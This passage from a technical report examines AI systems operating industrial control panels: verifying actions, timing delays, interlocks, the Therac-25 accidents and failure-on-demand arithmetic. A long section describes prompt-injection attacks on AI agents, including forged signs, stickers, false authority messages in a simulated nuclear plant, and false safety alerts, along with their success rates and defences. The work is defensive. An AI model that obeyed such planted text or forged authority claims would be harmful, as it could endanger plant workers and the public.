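All six models date from 2025. Lin, Yu and Karlsson (2026) report the same scores in a workshop version of the paper and point to a public leaderboard for later entries. Current models would presumably score higher, but SWITCH is easier than real operation. Each question is multiple-choice and covers a single step, and only five cases involve cancelling or restarting an action. The researchers left delayed effects and recovery from errors to later versions.

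### Did the attempt work?

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether a robot's attempt at a task had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77.

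The models did well when the outcome depended on whether an object had visibly moved. Their performance was close to chance when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of that kind. Pressing a button also depends on contact, and a finger that stops a millimetre short looks almost the same on camera as one that pushes the button in. An AI operator should therefore judge a press by how the machine responds, rather than by watching its own finger.

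Navasardyan and colleagues also found that models tended to label an attempt successful when the evidence was ambiguous, and that longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the recording to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by a little over two points.

A judge can also be too strict. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a test in which a model matched human verdicts on 78 of 100 robot clips. The model recognised 90 percent of the failures but only 66 percent of the successes. It was instructed to report success only if the robot had fully completed the task, which may explain some of its strictness.

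A strict judge of whether a press worked is not necessarily a safe one for a control panel. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failed presses but also reports failure after 34% of successful ones. If 990 of 1,000 presses work and 10 fail, it would catch nine of the failures but wrongly report failure about 337 times. An AI operator that presses again after each reported failure would then repeat about 337 commands that had already worked. Whether this does more damage than a lenient judge letting the operator carry on after a failed command depends on the control.

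Training a judge for one robot helps a great deal on that robot. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2 percent balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by the same robot model. On attempts from laboratories or robots absent from its training data, the judge separated successes from failures slightly less well than the general model it was built from. In FailBench, the five specialised detectors that could be compared with their base models also did worse than those models. A plant could reasonably train a judge on its own cabinets, but the judge would need new tests before being used at another plant.

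### Following progress and stopping in time

Some actions need a second action to end them. An operator who opens an inlet valve to fill a tank has to close it again, so verification includes judging how far the process has gone. Hansen and Xu report two measurements of this for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's July 2026 model for reasoning about robot tasks. The company's newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 produces movements instead (Parada, 2026).

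For the first measurement, the model assigns a video to one of five bands: 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 or 80–100 percent complete. It chose the right band 57.4 percent of the time, more often than the other models in the comparison. If a tank takes ten minutes to fill, each band covers two minutes, so a correct answer of "80–100 percent" could mean the tank has almost two minutes left or is about to overflow. Progress bands can help an AI operator notice that a process has stalled, but they are too coarse for it to judge when to close the valve.

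The second measurement, moment finding, is closer to what stopping requires. The model has to identify when an event happened, such as a cup becoming full. ER 2 achieved 91.3 percent accuracy, and its answers were on average 0.96 seconds away from the true moment. An error of this size causes an overrun of roughly:

overrun = rate × (lateness in recognising the moment + time to send the command + time the machine takes to stop)

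If the model is 0.96 seconds late, the command takes half a second and the pump runs on for 2 seconds, the total delay is about 3.5 seconds. With water flowing in at 2 litres per second, about 7 litres too many enter the tank, which hardly matters if the tank holds 5,000 litres. A conveyor belt moving at a metre per second would travel about 3.5 metres in the same time, which could seriously injure someone caught in it.

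An average can also hide a few large errors. A model would have a mean distance of 0.96 seconds if it were always about a second off, or if it were off by 0.3 seconds nine times out of ten and by almost 7 seconds the tenth time. In the second case, the tank would sometimes receive about 19 litres too many. Engineers who set a safety margin need to know the largest errors, which they can't get from the published average.

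When a model judges a finished recording, it can use what happened after the event, such as coffee running over the rim. A robot deciding when to stop pouring does not have those later frames. In the example on Google's developer page *Video understanding*, the model receives a complete video and returns the second at which the robot finished the task, or no time if it did not finish. ER 2 can also work on live video, so anyone planning to use it that way should measure its timing on a live process.

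### A tank that heats slowly

A delay between an action and its visible effect can lead an AI operator into serious error even if it reads every display correctly and never misses a button. Suppose the water in a tank is at 60°C and the operator has to bring it to 65°C. Each press of a "+" key raises the heater's power by one step, which eventually warms the water by 5°C. The thermometer is in a pipe some way from the heater, so the display shows no change for almost three minutes. The temperature then climbs for about 20 minutes before it levels off.

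One press would be right. But suppose that the AI looks at the display every 30 seconds and presses again whenever it sees no change. It presses at 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 seconds. At 180 seconds it sees the temperature rise, concludes that the last press worked, and stops. By then it has pressed six times, and the water is on its way to 90°C:

presses = delay ÷ time between looks = 180 ÷ 30 = 6

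overshoot = (presses − 1) × effect of one press = 5 × 5°C = 25°C

A faster AI that checked the display every 10 seconds would do worse. It would press 18 times, and the water would boil if the heater had enough power. The AI can make the same mistake when it corrects the temperature. When the display passes 65°C, it presses "−", sees the temperature still rising, and keeps pressing until it has turned the heater down much too far.

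People also make this mistake, for example with an unfamiliar shower, but they usually learn the delay after being scalded once or twice and remember it the next day. An AI agent that starts each job with no memory of the last one could repeat the mistake every time, unless someone writes the delay into its instructions.

The remedy is to decide before the press what should happen and by when. For the tank, the AI operator would record three expectations:

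- The heater's current rises within 5 seconds.
- The water temperature starts to rise within 4 minutes.
- The temperature settles between 64 and 66°C within 25 minutes.

It then presses once and waits. Meanwhile, it keeps watching for danger, such as a temperature above 70°C, but does not repeat the command. At each deadline it compares the display with what it expected, and if they differ, it stops and calls a person or follows a written fault procedure. It may press again only if there is evidence that the first press never took effect, such as an unchanged panel setting together with an unchanged heater current.

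If the current has not risen after 5 seconds, the operator knows, without waiting 25 minutes, that the command failed somewhere before the heater. If the current has risen but the water stays cold, the fault is more likely in the thermometer or the circulation, and more heating could make things worse.

The waiting times should come from records of the same operation, with enough margin to include the slowest normal run. The AI will report delays as failures if a deadline is too short, and will take longer to notice a real fault if it is too long. The operator also needs to record how the water temperature was changing before the press. If the water was already warming because of a hot day or another heater, a command that did nothing would appear to have worked.

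Research on computer screens gives some support for comparing a prediction with the outcome. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (2026) used 222 pairs of runs in which a legitimate step and a hijacked one ended on screens that matched pixel for pixel, so the final screen alone could not distinguish them. The study's method predicts what should follow from the action and measures how far the outcome departs from that prediction. Substituting a prediction from a different step lowered one version's detection score from 0.930 to 0.635, so much of the method's ability to detect hijacked steps depended on having the right prediction.

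Forming the right expectation is harder when part of the machine's state is hidden. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) contains pairs of cases in which the screen and the next action are identical but the results differ because of something that happened earlier. For example, the result of pasting text depends on what someone copied before. Similarly, the expected rise of 5°C in the tank depends on how full the tank is, which the temperature display does not show. The written expectation has to include such conditions.

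If the panel has a keypad, typing in a target of 65°C also removes part of the problem, because entering it six times has the same result as entering it once.

### Actions that need the check beforehand

Comparing afterwards is useful only if the operator can still put things right. An action may be impossible to undo even though its control has an opposite. An operator can close a valve again, but cannot separate the two liquids that it allowed to mix. Actions of this kind include:

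- Draining a tank, releasing a gas or adding a chemical to a batch.
- Switching on equipment while someone is working on it.
- Setting off equipment that works only once, such as a gas fire-extinguishing system.
- Shutting down a process that cannot simply restart, such as a furnace in which the contents will solidify.
- Deleting or overwriting settings of which no copy exists.

When the tank's display first moves, the water has already absorbed three minutes of extra heat, which turning the heater off does not remove. Because of this delay, the operator also has to treat an action as irreversible if a few minutes of the wrong command could cause damage, even if the process would eventually return to its earlier state.

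AI models have been much worse at taking precautions than at making things safe afterwards. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 161 simulated household tasks with 388 safety risks. About a quarter of the risks required a step before the dangerous action, such as moving a power strip away before pouring tea, and the rest required one afterwards, such as turning off the stove. The simulator checked each precaution at the moment it was due, because a test that checked only the final state would pass a robot that put an apple on a dirty plate and wiped the plate later.

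With only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3 percent of the tasks but only 33.8 percent safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 90.5 percent of the safety steps due after an action but 30.3 percent of the precautions due before one, and no other model did better on precautions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the later steps from the written record of what it has done, while precautions depend more on noticing something in the scene.

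The models could take precautions when told which ones were needed. Given the exact safety conditions, GPT-4o satisfied 94.1 percent of those that had to be met before acting, up from 16.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied all of them. Asking the models to list the hazards themselves helped less and lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 81.3 to 53.8 percent. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and worked in a simulated home, and newer ones probably notice more hazards. Still, the results support having engineers write the precautions into the procedure for each irreversible action and requiring the AI operator to confirm each one from fresh evidence.

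The simulation included no people who moved around and changed things. This is a serious omission for actions like switching on a breaker, because a technician may walk up to the equipment after the AI operator has checked that nobody is there. The AI operator therefore has to check both the panel and the area the action will affect immediately before pressing the control.

Where the process allows, the operator can also make the first step small. It can open a drain valve by 5 percent and confirm that the right tank's level is falling before opening it fully. If it has chosen the wrong valve, it loses a few litres instead of the whole tank. A breaker has no halfway position, so the operator must catch any mistake beforehand, either by checking the control before pressing it or by simulating the command before sending it to the machine.

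## False messages, labels and instructions

An AI operator can read the panel correctly, press the control it intended, check the result and still do harm because its information is false. It may drain a tank because of a forged message, or start the wrong pump because a label is out of date. People make both mistakes too, but an AI operator has an extra weakness. It receives its orders as text, in much the same way as it receives the text on labels, tags, pop-ups, procedures and messages, so it may mistake that text for orders.

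### Why a model may obey a label

A conventional controller accepts commands only in a fixed format and from fixed sources, so a notice taped to the cabinet cannot affect it. A language model receives the owner's task, the manual, the screenshot and any incoming messages together, and nothing reliably marks which of those words the model should obey. An attacker can exploit this by placing text where the model will read it and treat it as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

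*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes how false signs can affect robots. A genuine "do not enter" sign and a forged one both reach the model as pixels, with no record of who put up the sign. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on agents that browse the web, cites earlier work in which eye-catching pop-ups led agents to click on things an attacker controlled. Plant screens also have pop-ups, and an operator can't ignore them because most are genuine.

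A wrong label can also outweigh the rest of the picture, because vision-language models are better at reading words than at recognizing shapes. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) discusses this problem in CLIP, a model that many robots use to match pictures with words. A handwritten label on an object can make CLIP classify it as whatever the label names.

### Honest errors and deception

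Labels and instructions can mislead an AI operator even when nobody is trying to deceive it. A technician may swap two pumps' wiring and forget to swap the labels, or the operator may work from revision 6 of a procedure after the plant has adopted revision 7. The false text usually comes from an authorised source, so checking the sender does not help, but comparing the label with the wiring diagram or the revision number with the plant's register would.

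A deceiver is harder to deal with than a mistake, because a deceiver can try another message if the first fails and can copy whatever signs of authenticity the operator looks for. Text can also mislead when nobody has made a mistake. In one of Chang and colleagues' trials with a real robot arm, a nearby artwork included words telling the reader to stop and look around, and the robot refused a legitimate request.

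Most research on false text comes from security researchers, so the evidence is mainly about deception. Unintentional errors in text are probably more common in a well-guarded plant, but none of the experiments below measures how often an AI operator would catch one.

### Five agents in a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sent them misleading messages. The crew consisted of five agents, all running the same model: a senior reactor operator who had the final say, a reactor operator and a turbine operator who each ran one side of the plant, a field operator who made minor adjustments, and a safety adviser who reviewed decisions.

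The attacker, also a language model, could pose as an outside body such as a regulator, as a manager or maintenance worker, or as a supplier sending a revised procedure. It could also communicate through a compromised AI assistant that the crew consulted. It could send up to ten messages per session, and after each one it received a short summary of the message's effects.

The simulator tracked six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. An attack counted as successful only if the plant completely lost one of them. The result therefore depends on the state of the simulated plant, whereas many tests of this kind rely on another AI to judge whether a reply sounds harmful.

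To compare four models, Lee and colleagues recorded 149 sessions and replayed the same messages to each.

| Model running the crew | Sessions in which the plant lost a safety function | Share of 149 | Sessions that only this model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 |

At least one model failed in 50 of the 149 sessions, but all four never failed in the same one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely different weaknesses, though chance would produce similar counts. If each model failed at random at its own rate, at least one would fail in about 55 sessions, and all four would almost never fail in the same one. Replaying each session several times on the same model would show whether it fails consistently in particular sessions or only by chance.

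Lee and colleagues propose a defence in which the crew may act only if several different models all agree. They calculate that a panel of all four models would have prevented every loss in these sessions, though they call this an upper bound. In an emergency, however, an attacker could stop the crew from starting a cooling pump by convincing just one model that the pump is under repair.

### The same defence helped one model and may have hurt another

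In a second experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each session instead of following a recording. GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 23.7 percent of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done best in the replay, in 37.5 percent. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because Lee and colleagues had filtered the recorded sessions, but the replay range of 8.7 to 12.1 percent probably underestimates what an attacker who adapts could achieve.

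This experiment also tested ten added safeguards, including checking a message's signature, requiring a second agent's agreement for high-impact actions, and requiring the crew to cite a procedure. With all ten switched on, GPT's losses fell from 27.1 to 20.2 percent, while Claude's rose slightly, from 36.4 to 38.5 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude more often wrote its harmful decisions as ordinary prose, which the safeguards did not treat as actions to check.

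The safety adviser had a larger effect. During normal operation with all ten safeguards on, adding the adviser cut GPT's losses from 15 of 72 sessions to one. With Claude, losses rose from 24 of 72 to 31. In the logs, the adviser running on Claude approved many requests from false authorities that the one running on GPT rejected. GPT's improvement is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but Claude's seven additional losses could be partly due to chance. Lee and colleagues want repeated runs before anyone relies on the largest differences. Still, a plant owner who adds an AI adviser should test it with the same model that will run it.

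False claims of authority worked best, causing losses in 37.8 percent of such sessions with GPT and 54.2 percent with Claude. Almost all losses came within the first three messages, so limiting conversation length would not protect the crew much.

NRT-Bench has no visual panel. Its agents receive the plant's state as text, so they cannot misread a gauge or miss a button. A program with fixed rules stands in for the person who approves high-impact actions, and a real supervisor might catch more or fewer false requests. The two commercial models are small, and the strongest current models may resist false messages better.

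### False signs in front of a camera

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists printed text among the physical means of attacking a robot. The best-known experiments are in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which tested misleading signs on AI systems that control vehicles and drones. The signs succeeded in up to 95.5 percent of attempts against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8 percent against a driving system and 72.8 percent against a drone choosing a landing place. Against a real robot vehicle, they succeeded in at least 87 percent of attempts.

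These figures apply to an attacker who knew the system's instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand. Plain signs sometimes failed. In one example, the driving system stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but a redesigned sign with the same wording made it drive on.

Iranmanesh and Liu studied a simulated household robot that fetches objects. Stickers bearing the name of the wanted object misled it in 67.8 percent of 59 episodes, and in some of these it delivered the wrong object. They chose the 59 from 1,199 episodes because the robot often failed even without stickers. They also had to add CLIP, which matches pictures with words, to the robot's vision because its original object detector does not work that way. The study therefore shows that stickers can mislead a robot built like this, but it does not estimate how often household robots in general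 would fail.

The robot stored the false name from the stickers in its map of the room and kept using it after the stickers were out of sight. An AI operator that maps a panel once and then works from the map could likewise repeat a labelling error even after someone has corrected the label.

In tests on screens, *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that a specially computed image patch caused a real effect in 20.3 percent of 600 cases with computer-use agents. *MIRAGE* (2026), unrelated to the web-agent paper of the same name, tested five agents that operate phone apps and found all of them vulnerable to misleading content posted by other users. Realistic-looking content worked no better than crude content, so a filter for odd-looking images would not reliably catch misleading content.

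### Checking who gave the order

A digital signature is a code attached to a message that lets software check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it. If ordinary software discards unsigned orders before the model sees them, a stranger posing as the plant manager cannot use such orders to deceive the model.

Merely telling the model who is speaking is a much weaker defense. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested an attack that stops a robot by adding false safety alerts to the transcript of its microphone audio. In one setup, the transcript labeled the owner's voice as verified and the alert's speaker as unknown. Three of the four models stopped about as often as they did without the labels, or more often. When the owner's orders came through a separate text channel, the alerts stopped the robot in only 2.2 to 3.9 percent of trials, compared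 with 4.9 to 14.0 percent when everything came through the microphone.

NRT-Bench tested its signature check only in combination with its nine other safeguards, so its results do not show what the check contributes. A valid signature also does not show that a message is correct. An outdated procedure from the plant's own engineering office would have a valid signature, and so would a message from a supplier whose computers an attacker controls.

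An authorised person can also give a harmful order, and models do not reliably refuse. In *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave hazardous orders to five models acting as simulated household robots. The models refused 32 to 90 percent of orders to harm a person, but only 2 to 28 percent of orders to damage the surroundings. Orders at a control panel, such as "close the cooling valve", often mention no person even when people could get hurt, so they are probably more like the orders the models seldom refused. Newer models than these five may refuse more.

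The benchmark also included disguised versions of the orders. According to its written conclusion, the disguises greatly reduced refusals, but its tables show higher average refusal rates for the disguised orders in 12 of 15 comparisons. The results for the plain orders are therefore better evidence.

### Ranking actions by their consequences

Fixed rules can limit the damage from a false message that gets through. In NRT-Bench, ordinary software assigned each action a level from the type of action, the equipment and the state of the plant. Low-level actions took effect directly, higher ones needed approval, and some were forbidden. For safety equipment, the levels included:

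| Action | Normal operation | Abnormal | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge an alarm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Make a minor adjustment | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Make a major adjustment | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bypass the equipment | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The agents could not choose the level, and the software ignored urgency and claimed authority, so a message that called a major adjustment "routine" didn't change the adjustment's level.

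These rules were active in every session, including those in which the plant lost a safety function. They can block an action that is always wrong, but not a permitted action that is wrong at that moment, and they don't help if a false message persuades the crew not to act. An attacker may also obtain the approval. When the attacker tried to get around the stand-in for human approval, the plant lost a safety function in 37.5 percent of sessions with GPT and 49.2 percent with Claude.

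The ranking also depends on knowing the state of the plant, which the simulator calculated from its own data. If an AI operator had to read the state from a panel instead, a misleading display could cause a dangerous action to be ranked too low, so the software should get the state directly from the controller where possible.

### Reading the order back

Repeating each order aloud, as PIBOT did at the helm, is a good defence against honest mistakes. The repetition is more useful if it includes the expected effect. An operator who hears "closing valve 12, which stops cooling water to pump 3" may realise that they asked for the wrong valve.

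Reading an order back does little against deception if the AI repeats it to whoever sent it, because someone posing as the plant manager will confirm a false order. The AI has to repeat the order through a different channel to a person it already knows to be in charge. This takes time, and someone who receives hundreds of confirmations a day may stop listening. None of these studies measured how many errors reading orders back would catch.

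### Refusing instructions found in the scene

The simplest rule is for the AI to take orders only from its owner and ignore any instruction it sees on a sign, label or screen. Chang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on an image-editing agent running GPT-4o. The pictures contained either misleading instructions or useful warnings, such as a copyright notice forbidding changes. With the filter on, the agent followed none of the misleading instructions but also none of the warnings.

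Their alternative splits the work into three calls to a model. The first lists all the text in the picture, the second classifies that text as a legitimate restriction or an attempt to divert the task, and the third plans the action. Across seven ways of presenting the text, the agent followed at most 5.3 percent of the misleading instructions and at least 80.7 percent of the useful ones. Results varied by model, and the weakest followed only 38 percent of the useful text even with the three calls. Three calls also take longer than one, so the panel has more time to change before the agent presses a control.

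Neither method is designed to catch a false statement that contains no instruction. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) left the user's order unchanged and altered only the description of the surroundings that the planning model received. A real humanoid robot then left its route midway. The researchers typed the description by hand, so the experiment does not show that a camera would have produced it. But on a control panel, the false message "tank 2 is empty" could do as much damage as the instruction "open the valve to tank 2", so the AI has to check the message against the level gauge, like any other reading.

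### Signs that an operator must obey

An AI operating a control panel cannot safely ignore all the text it sees, because an operator must obey some of it. A "do not operate" tag on a breaker may mean that a technician is working on the circuit. If the AI ignores the tag and turns the breaker on because its owner told it to, it could kill the technician. Plants often lock the breaker as well, but the AI should not rely on a lock being there.

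Chang and colleagues' robot arm showed this failure on a small scale. A handwritten note warned against touching a toy because its paint was still wet. When ordered to move the toy, the GPT-4o agent did so, while the version with the separate judging step stopped and raised an alert. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) reports a more recent, encouraging result. Researchers digitally removed the specific instructions from photographs of signs, leaving only general words such as "DANGER". The walking robot's model still identified where not to go, using barriers and other objects in the picture.

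A reasonable rule is that text in the scene can forbid an action but never authorise one. The AI would not close a breaker if a tag forbade it, and a note saying "safe to close" would not give it permission. If a label says "open vent before starting pump", the AI does not start the pump until it has checked the current procedure and the vent. The rule would also have stopped an AI from treating an occupied rooftop as safe because of a false landing sign, which Chang and colleagues copied from the CHAI experiments.

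If an AI operator stops for any alert, anyone with a printer can stop the machine by posting a false one. Steinberg and Gal found that telling a model to distrust alerts also made it respond less to real hazards, and under the strictest instructions it didn't respond to them at all. False alerts about things a camera could check, such as a hand in the work area, rarely stopped the robot, but false reports of a fault inside a motor stopped it more often. Two different false alerts also stopped it more often than the same one repeated, apparently because the models took them as independent confirmation. An AI operator should count two alerts as independent only if they come from separate sensors or from people it can identify.

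Stopping can be dangerous too. If a false tag makes the AI stop while a tank is filling, the tank can overflow. The procedure therefore has to specify how to stop safely at each stage, such as by closing the inlet first, and whom the AI should call. That person can check the tag against the plant's maintenance records. The AI should not remove a tag or decide by itself that it is out of date. It also should not take a missing tag as proof that nobody is working on the equipment, since tags fall off and people forget to hang them.

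## Interlocks and other automatic protection

An interlock can be a physical device or a rule in a control program, and it can block an action or force a machine into a safe state. The interlock on a microwave oven's door cuts off the microwaves when the door opens, whatever anyone has pressed on the panel. It doesn't depend on the cook's judgement, so it works just as well when the cook is distracted or is a robot. When an AI operator has misread a gauge, mistaken the mode or believed a forged message, an interlock may be the only thing that prevents its command from doing damage.

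### Protection that shares nothing with the panel

Suppose that the heater in the water tank will catch fire if it runs without water. A plant could guard against this in three ways:

- An instruction tells the AI operator never to switch on the heater when the level display reads below 20 percent.
- A rule in the controller's program rejects the "heater on" command when the level sensor reads below 20 percent.
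- A float in the tank opens a switch in the heater's power supply when the water drops too low.

The instruction fails if the AI misreads the display. The controller's rule still works in that case, but it fails if the level sensor sticks at 60 percent. The display uses the same sensor, so the AI sees a healthy level and switches on the heater, and the controller accepts the command. The float works in both cases because it is independent of the panel, the controller and the level sensor.

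Protection is independent if no single fault can both cause the dangerous command and disable the protection. Engineers have to check this for every part, including the power supply and the device that finally acts. For example, if the float and the controller switch the heater off through the same relay, and its contacts weld together, neither can turn the heater off. Engineers also have to check the settings. If the AI operator can change the 20 percent limit on another page of the same screen, the controller's rule depends on the AI.

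### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that it gave patients massive overdoses six times between June 1985 and January 1987, although hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines. It could treat shallow tissue with an electron beam, or deeper tissue with X-rays produced from that beam. Each mode needed different beam settings and a different position for a turntable in the beam's path.

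The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key through the remaining fields and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of 202. It treated the fault as a pause, so she could resume treatment by pressing a single key. She did, as she had after many harmless stops, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up. Leveson and Turner cite simulations suggesting that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of 180. He died five months later. A second patient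 in Tyler received an overdose the next month and died within three weeks.

The software error behind both accidents depended on typing speed. One part of the program read the mode and set the beam, whose magnets alone took about 8 seconds to adjust. Another part positioned the turntable. If the operator corrected the mode after the first part had read it, the program positioned the turntable for the new mode but left the beam set for the old one, and it never compared the two. The hospital's physicist had to practise typing fast enough before he could reproduce the fault at will, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them about the speed.

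Once a computer-use agent has decided what to enter, it can fill in, correct and confirm a field in a fraction of a second. Old control software may contain errors that no human operator has ever been quick enough to trigger. In a harmless example, Bigham's target computers mishandled commands that arrived too quickly.

The Therac-25 had some automatic protection, but it acted too slowly. An interlock took about 0.3 seconds to shut off the beam, and the overdose took less than a second. Leveson and Turner explain that the intense beam also saturated the dose sensors, so they indicated a low dose. Designers of automatic protection for an AI operator therefore need to know how fast harm can develop and whether the sensors will still work during the failure they are meant to detect.

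#### The same error on a machine with interlocks

The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but it hurt nobody because independent circuits kept the beam off when the error occurred. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. He found that new students made many different mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that some of these sequences triggered the error.

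This is strong evidence for hardware interlocks, because the same error occurred on two machines that differed in their protection. It also shows that a new kind of operator can trigger the protection far more often than the old one. Experienced staff learn to avoid the sequences that make a machine malfunction, often without knowing why, but an AI operator that replaces them starts out more like the students.

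AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without any justification. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch and modified the machines. It told users that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

AECL eventually added a circuit that stops the beam after a single abnormal pulse, and a hardware interlock on the turntable's position. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the accidents, that software still often replaces such interlocks or controls the ones that remain. A plant owner who brings in an AI operator therefore cannot assume that something labelled "interlock"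 is separate hardware.

### Safeguards that rely on a human body

Many safeguards on control panels work only because the operator is a person. The table shows what each one depends on and what changes when a robot operates the panel.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | With a robot at the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hand control | Both of the operator's hands are on the buttons, so neither is in the machine | The robot's hands are safe, but a person can still reach in |
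| Cover over a button | Lifting the cover takes a deliberate act and gives the operator a moment to reconsider | It still prevents accidental presses, but lifting it is just another step in the plan |
| Hold-to-run switch | A person who faints or falls lets go | A robot whose software crashes may freeze with its finger on the switch |
| Key switch | Only trained people carry a key | Staff may leave the key in the switch so that the robot can work |
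| Lockout padlock | The technician at risk keeps the only key | It still works, as long as it holds the right power switch open |
| Emergency stop | Someone nearby sees the danger and can reach the button | It still stops the machine, but perhaps not the robot |

The two-hand control fails most clearly. A worker at a metal press has to push two buttons, set well apart, to bring the press down. The most common type also requires the worker to push both within half a second of each other, so that nobody can wedge one down and keep a hand free. A two-armed robot can meet both requirements while a person reaches into the press to straighten a sheet of metal. ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, defines a two-hand control as protecting only the person who operates it. If a robot pushes the buttons, the press needs a device that detects people, such as a light curtain,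 which stops the press when a hand breaks one of its light beams.

A hold-to-run switch has a similar fault. It protects people because a person in trouble usually stops pressing. A robot arm may hold its position when its program stops responding, which keeps the switch pressed and the machine running. The robot would need a separate device that pulls its finger back, or cuts the machine's power, as soon as its software stops sending a regular signal. This device would not stop the machine if the software were running normally but had failed to detect an injured person.

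Lockout padlocks lose the least effectiveness when an AI replaces a human operator. Before working on a pump, a technician switches off its power at an isolator (a switch that disconnects the equipment completely), locks the isolator in the off position and keeps the key. No command from a computer-use agent or a robot can then start the pump, because no power reaches it. A "do not operate" tag, by contrast, works only if the AI reads it and obeys.

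When a robot operates a machine, an emergency stop on either one may leave the other moving. For example, pressing the stop on a conveyor may not stop the robot's arm. One button should stop both, unless stopping the arm where it is could trap someone. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires that resetting the button alone not restart the machine. With a person at the panel, the restart is a separate decision by someone who can see why the machine stopped. An AI operator might reset the button and press "start" because its task is unfinished, much as the operator in Tyler pressed the key to continue. Only a person should be able to reset an emergency stop, at the machine and with a key that the robot does not have.

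Computer-use agents can defeat some safeguards that are meant to make a person pause. An agent can click "yes" in an "Are you sure?" dialog as easily as it clicks any other button. Leveson and Turner describe a related problem with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, whose designers let operators confirm old values with the return key instead of retyping them, which saved time but removed a check.

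Robot standards mostly address dangers other than those of a robot operating another machine's controls. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, deals mainly with harm that a robot and its work cell could do to people nearby. A robot that presses a separate machine's start button also exposes people to that machine's dangers. *Establishing Standards for Embodied AI*, in Communications of the ACM, describes comprehensive standards for embodied AI as "currently lacking" and proposes borrowing from those for electric cars. It calls for fail-safes and emergency stops but does not discuss robots that operate other machines' panels. A plant owner would therefore have to check each safeguard on the existing panel.

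### What happens when demands increase

An interlock can break without anyone noticing. If the float in the water tank jams, nothing looks wrong until someone tests it or the water runs low. Engineers use the term "demand" for an occasion when a protective function has to act, and "probability of failure on demand" (PFD) for the chance that it doesn't work then. The main standards for calculating PFD are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which covers process plants. IEC 61508 defines "high demand mode" as more than one demand a year (quoted in Intertek, 2026). A home smoke alarm is a typical low-demand device.

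The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a protective function suffers 0.01 dangerous undetected failures a year, or one a century, and that staff test it once a year and repair any fault they find. A failure can occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half a year. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, gives the formula:

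PFD = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005

If human operators cause one demand every ten years, and nothing else stands between a failed function and an accident, then:

accidents per year = demands per year × PFD = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005

That is one accident in 2,000 years. Now suppose that an AI operator takes over and causes 100 demands a year. The same multiplication gives 0.5 accidents a year, or one every two years, which is too high. The function still breaks only once a century on average, and it stops every dangerous command while it works. After it breaks, the next demand causes an accident, and people notice and repair the function. Each failure can cause at most one accident, so the rate cannot rise above 0.01 a year. For this reason, HSE restricts its formula to low demand.

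If demands come at random and the first accident always leads to a repair, the accident rate is approximately:

accidents per year = F × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ (DT)]

where F is the failure rate, D the number of demands a year and T the test interval in years.

| Demands per year | Simple multiplication | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0090 |
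| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

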